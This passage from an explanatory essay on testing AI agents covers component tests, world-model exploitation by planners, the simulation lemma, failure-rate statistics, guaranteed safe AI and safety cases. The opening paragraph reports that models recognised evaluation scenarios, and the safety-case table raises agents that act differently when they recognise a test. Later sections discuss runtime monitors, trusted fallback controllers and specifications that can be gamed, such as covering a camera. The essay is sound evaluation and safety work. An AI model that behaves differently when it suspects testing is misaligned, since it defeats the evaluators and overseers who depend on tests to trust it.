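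Sometimes no version of a test is realistic enough. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected a high level of unspoken awareness in the remaining runs (quoted in Willison, 2025). Similarly, Apollo Research did not believe that it could learn much about Claude Opus 4.6's alignment without substantial further experiments.

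## What component tests establish about the full system

If an agent fails a unit-level test and the reference answers are right, one of its components gives wrong answers on the tested inputs. This fault may not lower the agent's score. A pass shows only that the component works on the tested inputs. For example, an agent that matches the exact posterior in a thousand four-lever rooms may still fail in a room with forty levers.

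A substitution test shows where improving an agent would help. If giving an agent correct beliefs raises its success rate from 60% to 85%, perfecting its inference step would add 25 percentage points on that task, but only if the rest of the agent stays the same.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, provide evidence of how much this condition matters. They tested whether failures came from a planner's search or from its scoring, a question on which Gao and colleagues disagreed with You and colleagues. For tasks with a known solution, they scored that solution with the planner's own cost function. If the solution had a lower cost than every plan the planner had tried, the search had missed it; otherwise, the scoring was at fault.

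With the world model DINO-WM on the block-pushing task PushT, the search caused 17 of 20 failures, but doubling the distance to the goal turned half of the PushT failures into scoring failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the scoring caused every failure. The best remedy there was to stop using the model and average the actions of similar demonstrations, which solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the demonstrations. Each diagnosis therefore applies only to the model, task and distance tested. Jia and colleagues warn that finding a search failure doesn't guarantee that a larger search will succeed.

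### Why component scores do not multiply

Suppose an agent's inferred hypothesis is right within some tolerance 95% of the time, and its planner succeeds 95% of the time when given the true hypothesis. Multiplying the two suggests that the whole agent will succeed 90% of the time. These invented figures show how that can be wrong:

| Inferred hypothesis | How often | Planner's success rate | Contribution |
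|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60% | 95% | 57.0% |
| Near the truth | 35% | 70% | 24.5% |
| Wrong | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Whole agent | 100% | | 82.0% |

The agent fails 18% of the time, nearly twice the rate given by the multiplication. Both component scores are correct, but the planner was tested on true hypotheses, and in the full agent it receives a true hypothesis only 60% of the time. A tester can avoid the mistake by recording the hypotheses the inference step produces and testing the planner on those.

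The table also shows that making every inferred hypothesis exact would help most, adding 13 points. Raising the planner's success on near misses from 70% to 90% would add 7, and making the planner perfect on exact hypotheses would add 3. A developer could not rank these repairs from the two scores of 95% alone.

Multiplying component success rates also assumes that the components fail independently. If two components each work in 70% of episodes, multiplication predicts that both work in 49%. The true figure is 70% if they always fail in the same episodes and 40% if they never do.

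Learned planners have the same problem. Jia and colleagues tested a cost function on Metaworld that separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when it scored real outcomes, but only 0.54, close to guessing, when it scored the world model's predictions, as it must during planning. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a milder case. A learned cost function's average error rose 74%, from 10.4 video frames on real states to 18.0 on states that the world model had predicted. The increase was only 3% with the version of the world model on which the researchers had developed their method, so they didn't see the problem until they tried a second version. Training the cost function on both real and predicted states reduced the 74% increase to 11%.

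An agent can also do better than its component scores suggest, because it can notice a failure and try again. If each attempt had an 82% chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But an agent with a wrong hypothesis will often repeat its mistake, so the attempts are rarely independent. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that did not observe the real outcomes of its actions succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it observe and replan after every step raised its success rate only to 30%, because it still had to compare a short imagined future with a distant goal. Measuring how much feedback helps a particular agent therefore requires an end-to-end test.

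### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, is the standard way to bound how wrong an agent's plans can be, given the measured error of its world model. It compares the total reward that a policy earns in the real environment with the total that the same policy earns in the model.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out its assumptions. The environment and the model have the same states and actions, the policy depends only on the present state, which the agent can see, and every reward is between 0 and 1. A discount $\gamma$ makes each step's reward count slightly less than the one before. In every state, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\delta$ in total variation. If the model also has the rewards exactly right, then

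$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's value in the environment and $\hat{V}$ its value in the model.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\delta$ is 0.01, so the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 99. A policy that earns the full reward at every step has a value of only 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

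Part of the problem is that the original proof overcounts. It allows the model to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so beyond 100 steps the misplaced probability adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr correct this, which lowers the bound to 49.7, and they show that it can't go lower by giving an example that reaches it. In the example, an agent is in a state that gives 1 point at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives nothing. The policy's value is 100 in reality and 50.3 in the model.

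Even with this improvement, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for planning. A developer usually wants to know how much worse the policy planned in the model is than the best possible policy. The model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen policy's value, so the bound on this gap is twice as large, at 99.5.

The tester would need a $\delta$ of about 0.0001 to guarantee a value error of at most 1 point out of 100. The accuracy requirement is usually less strict when the agent plans less far ahead. With a discount of 0.9, the largest possible value is 10, and an error of 0.01 per step changes a policy's value by at most 0.83.

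These are worst cases, and a model with an error of 0.01 may work very well. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits inside the model, so an error in a room the agent never enters doesn't count. However, the tester can't compute that average until the planner has used the faulty model to choose a policy.

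### How a planner finds its model's errors

Suppose a world model learns the lever room from 10,000 recorded pulls, only ten of which are of lever D. It predicts A, B and C perfectly but gives D a 100% chance of opening the door, when the true chance is 10%. Its average error over the recordings is 0.0009. The planner pulls D every time because the model rates it above B, which works 80% of the time. The average error on the planner's own pulls is 0.9, a thousand times the error on the recordings.

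Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, express this with a coverage constant $\kappa$. If a policy takes each action in each state at most $\kappa$ times as often as the recordings do, the average error under that policy is at most $\kappa$ times the average error on the recordings. Here $\kappa$ is 1,000. If the recordings contained no pulls of D, no value of $\kappa$ would be large enough, so there would be no guarantee.

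A tester can search for errors in a learned world model by training a second agent in the real environment and rewarding it for reaching situations where the model predicts badly. Dann and colleagues prove that the most error this agent can collect limits how far the model can misjudge the value of any policy, up to a constant that depends on how smoothly values change between states. The search needs access to the real environment, or a good simulator of it, and the limit holds only if the second agent finds the worst cases.

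A planner can also choose badly when the data has no gaps. Suppose every plan is really worth 50 points and the model's estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest estimate will be 57.7 points among 10 plans, 62.5 among 100, and 69.3 among 10,000. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. It does no harm when all the plans are equally good, but when they differ, the planner can choose an overrated plan over a better one.

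Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how longer search affects a planner's success by carrying out its current plan after every round. In a task where a dot has to get through a door in a wall, the plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the cost predicted by the model kept falling. That predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. The fault came partly from the training data, in which some recorded positions disagreed with the images. Adding a small network that checks whether the planned actions match the predicted movements raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

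An easy test for any planner is to count the problems it solves in some round but fails in the last one. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. The count overstates how many problems stopping earlier could recover, because planners solve different problems in different rounds. In the wall task, the planner solved 122 of 148 problems at some point and lost 64 of them, but stopping after the best single round would have saved only about 25.

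A stronger search doesn't always exploit a learned model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients through the model with planners that sample. All overestimated their rewards by similar amounts, and the paper found no evidence that its main method, which combines the two approaches, exploited the model more than sampling did. Evaluators should therefore measure whether each agent's planner exploits its model.

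Exploitation is hard to rule out in theory. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, almost any imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, even if it considers only nearly optimal ones. The exceptions are models that rank every pair of policies correctly and cases where all policies are equally good. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find a misranked pair, or that the difference between the two policies will be large.

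The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible, defined as one where model and reality disagree by more than 1 point each. With an error of 0.01 per step, the limit is 11 steps. Strictly, this limit applies to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discount $\gamma$ can be at most about 0.91.

Developers can reduce exploitation by keeping the search close to actions in the recordings, though *Back on Track* (2026) says that this doesn't eliminate the problem. They can also retrain the model on the planner's failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the world model LeWM predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp missed. Retraining raised the success rate on the harder goals from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another model, PLDM. But a retrained model is a new component, so the tester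 has to repeat the earlier tests.

### What a run without failures proves

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 4.9%, so 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit after $n$ trials without a failure is approximately $3/n$, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

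*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and concludes that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. This is only probable because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of such a run. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive three million miles without needing help.

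The trials must also be independent. If 300 trials are ten attempts in each of 30 rooms, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails in a given room, the tester has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the share of rooms where the agent fails is then 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of case in the test. If 5% of the rooms the agent meets in use are of a kind the tester never tried, its overall failure rate could be as high as 6%. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the agent itself can change the cases it meets, for example if people drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

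When components are tested separately and none fails, the upper limit on the whole agent's failure rate is weaker than the limit for each component. Suppose perception, inference and planning each complete 300 trials without a failure, which limits each component's failure rate to 1% with 95% confidence. If the agent fails only when at least one component does, the limit for the whole agent is 3%, and the chance that at least one of the three component limits is wrong can be as high as 15%. Restoring 95% confidence in the 3% limit takes about 410 failure-free trials per component. Testing the whole agent 300 times without a failure would have given a 1% limit directly, so component tests save effort only when each takes much less effort to run than a test of the whole agent.

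Backup components can make the limit much stronger. If two alarm detectors each miss 1% of dangers and their failures are independent, both miss only one danger in 10,000. But if the second misses 10% of the dangers that the first misses, both miss one in 1,000. Two networks trained on the same recordings are likely to share some failures, so the tester should measure how often they fail together.

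### Guarantees built on a world model

Testing can't show that an agent will never do something dangerous, because there are always inputs that nobody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They argue for "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

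In the lever room, the specification might require the chance of setting off the alarm in a day to stay below 1%. The world model might give only an upper bound on the probability that each pull sets off the alarm, which is 0.0001 for A, B or C and 0.2 for D. The verifier can then prove that any plan with up to 50 pulls, none of them of D, keeps the risk below 0.5%. The strongest argument for the approach is that this proof covers every such plan, including ones that no tester has tried, however the planner came up with them.

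Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a related design called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would keep many hypotheses about the world, with a probability for each, and use them to estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm. It would block the action if that chance was too high. Suppose it is 97% sure that D is harmless but gives a 3% probability to a hypothesis under which D sets off the alarm half the time. The estimated risk is 1.5%, so with a limit of 1% it would block the pull. A system that relied only on its most probable hypothesis would allow it.

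One objection is that such guarantees apply to the model, not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which gives ranges wide enough to contain the truth, as the lever room's model does. But wide ranges can make the guarantee useless. If the tester could promise only that each pull of A, B or C has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, the upper limit on the chance of an alarm in 50 pulls would be 39%. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that anyone can produce sound ranges narrow enough to be useful.

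A deeper objection is that harm must be expressible in the model's variables. If the model of the lever room has no variable for people, nobody can write a specification that protects them, and Scientist AI would assign zero probability to hurting someone. Averaging over many hypotheses doesn't fix this misspecification if none of them includes the danger. A neural world model may represent people without a readable variable for them. If the tester instead defines safety by what the camera shows, covering the camera could count as safe.

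One option is to train a model to predict the relevant variables directly, such as whether someone is in the corridor. That makes the specification easy to write, but the tester still has to trust the model's predictions in unfamiliar situations. Another is to build the model from programs that people can read, which takes far more work. A third is to guarantee something narrower, such as "the robot never pulls D while the corridor sensor detects someone", which involves only a few variables.

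The narrow version seems achievable, but it leaves out many of the harms people worry about most. Another critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, or a sound overapproximation of that psychology. None of the three replies answers the question.

Supporters also propose monitoring the agent while it runs and switching to a simple, trusted controller if observations stop matching the model. The critic who doubts the ranges says a real guarantee would make this pointless, but that seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring checks whether it is. However, monitoring only helps if the mismatch appears in the agent's observations early enough to prevent the harm.

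A trusted controller can also make the proof easier, because the verifier only has to show that for a short period, perhaps the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which that controller could recover. If the risk is 1% per step, the limit on the total risk is 2% for two steps and 63% for a hundred. Fifty two-step periods in a row would still add up to 63% if the 1% risk remained at every step, so the benefit comes from observing the real state between periods and stopping when something is wrong.

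### Stating what each result depends on

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine results about separate components. Each component has a contract that states its assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. The contracts fit together if each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components that use its output.

Contracts would have exposed the mistake in the 90% estimate. The planner's contract guaranteed 95% success given the true hypothesis, but the inference step guaranteed only a hypothesis within tolerance. A matching contract would guarantee that the planner succeeds at least 70% of the time given any hypothesis within tolerance. Multiplying this by the inference step's 95% success rate gives a combined guarantee of 66.5%. This is a valid lower limit, unlike 90%, though it is well below the real success rate of 82%. Separate contracts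 for exact and near hypotheses would bring the limit closer to the real rate.

An agent's components also form a loop, because the planner's actions determine what the inference step sees next. It would be circular to assume normal inputs when proving that the planner behaves well, and then use the planner's good behaviour to prove that the inputs are normal. The usual solution is to check that every assumption holds at the start, then prove that if they all hold at one step, they also hold at the next. If each step has a small chance of breaking an assumption, these chances add up over the episode.

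A safety case puts such arguments together for a particular use. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose in a stated environment. For a robot in the lever room, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misreads the door less than 1% of the time | 300 varied images without an error | Lighting like that in the images |
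| The agent's beliefs are close to the exact posterior | Unit-level tests | One lever controls the door |
| The planner avoids lever D | Tests on beliefs recorded from the full agent | The same world model and harness |
| The robot behaves as it did in the tests | Comparison with logs of real use | The agent doesn't act differently when it recognises a test |

The operator can use the last column to see which changes to watch for. If someone changes the lighting, the first claim needs new evidence, while a new harness affects the third claim and possibly others. Without this column, a team could replace the world model and keep relying on planner tests that no longer apply.

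The same column limits how confident anyone can be in the final claim. If a safety case rests on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. A calculated failure rate of one in 1,000 that depends on all ten then means little. Further trials of the same kind would not reduce that 40%, so the tester should check the least certain assumption next.
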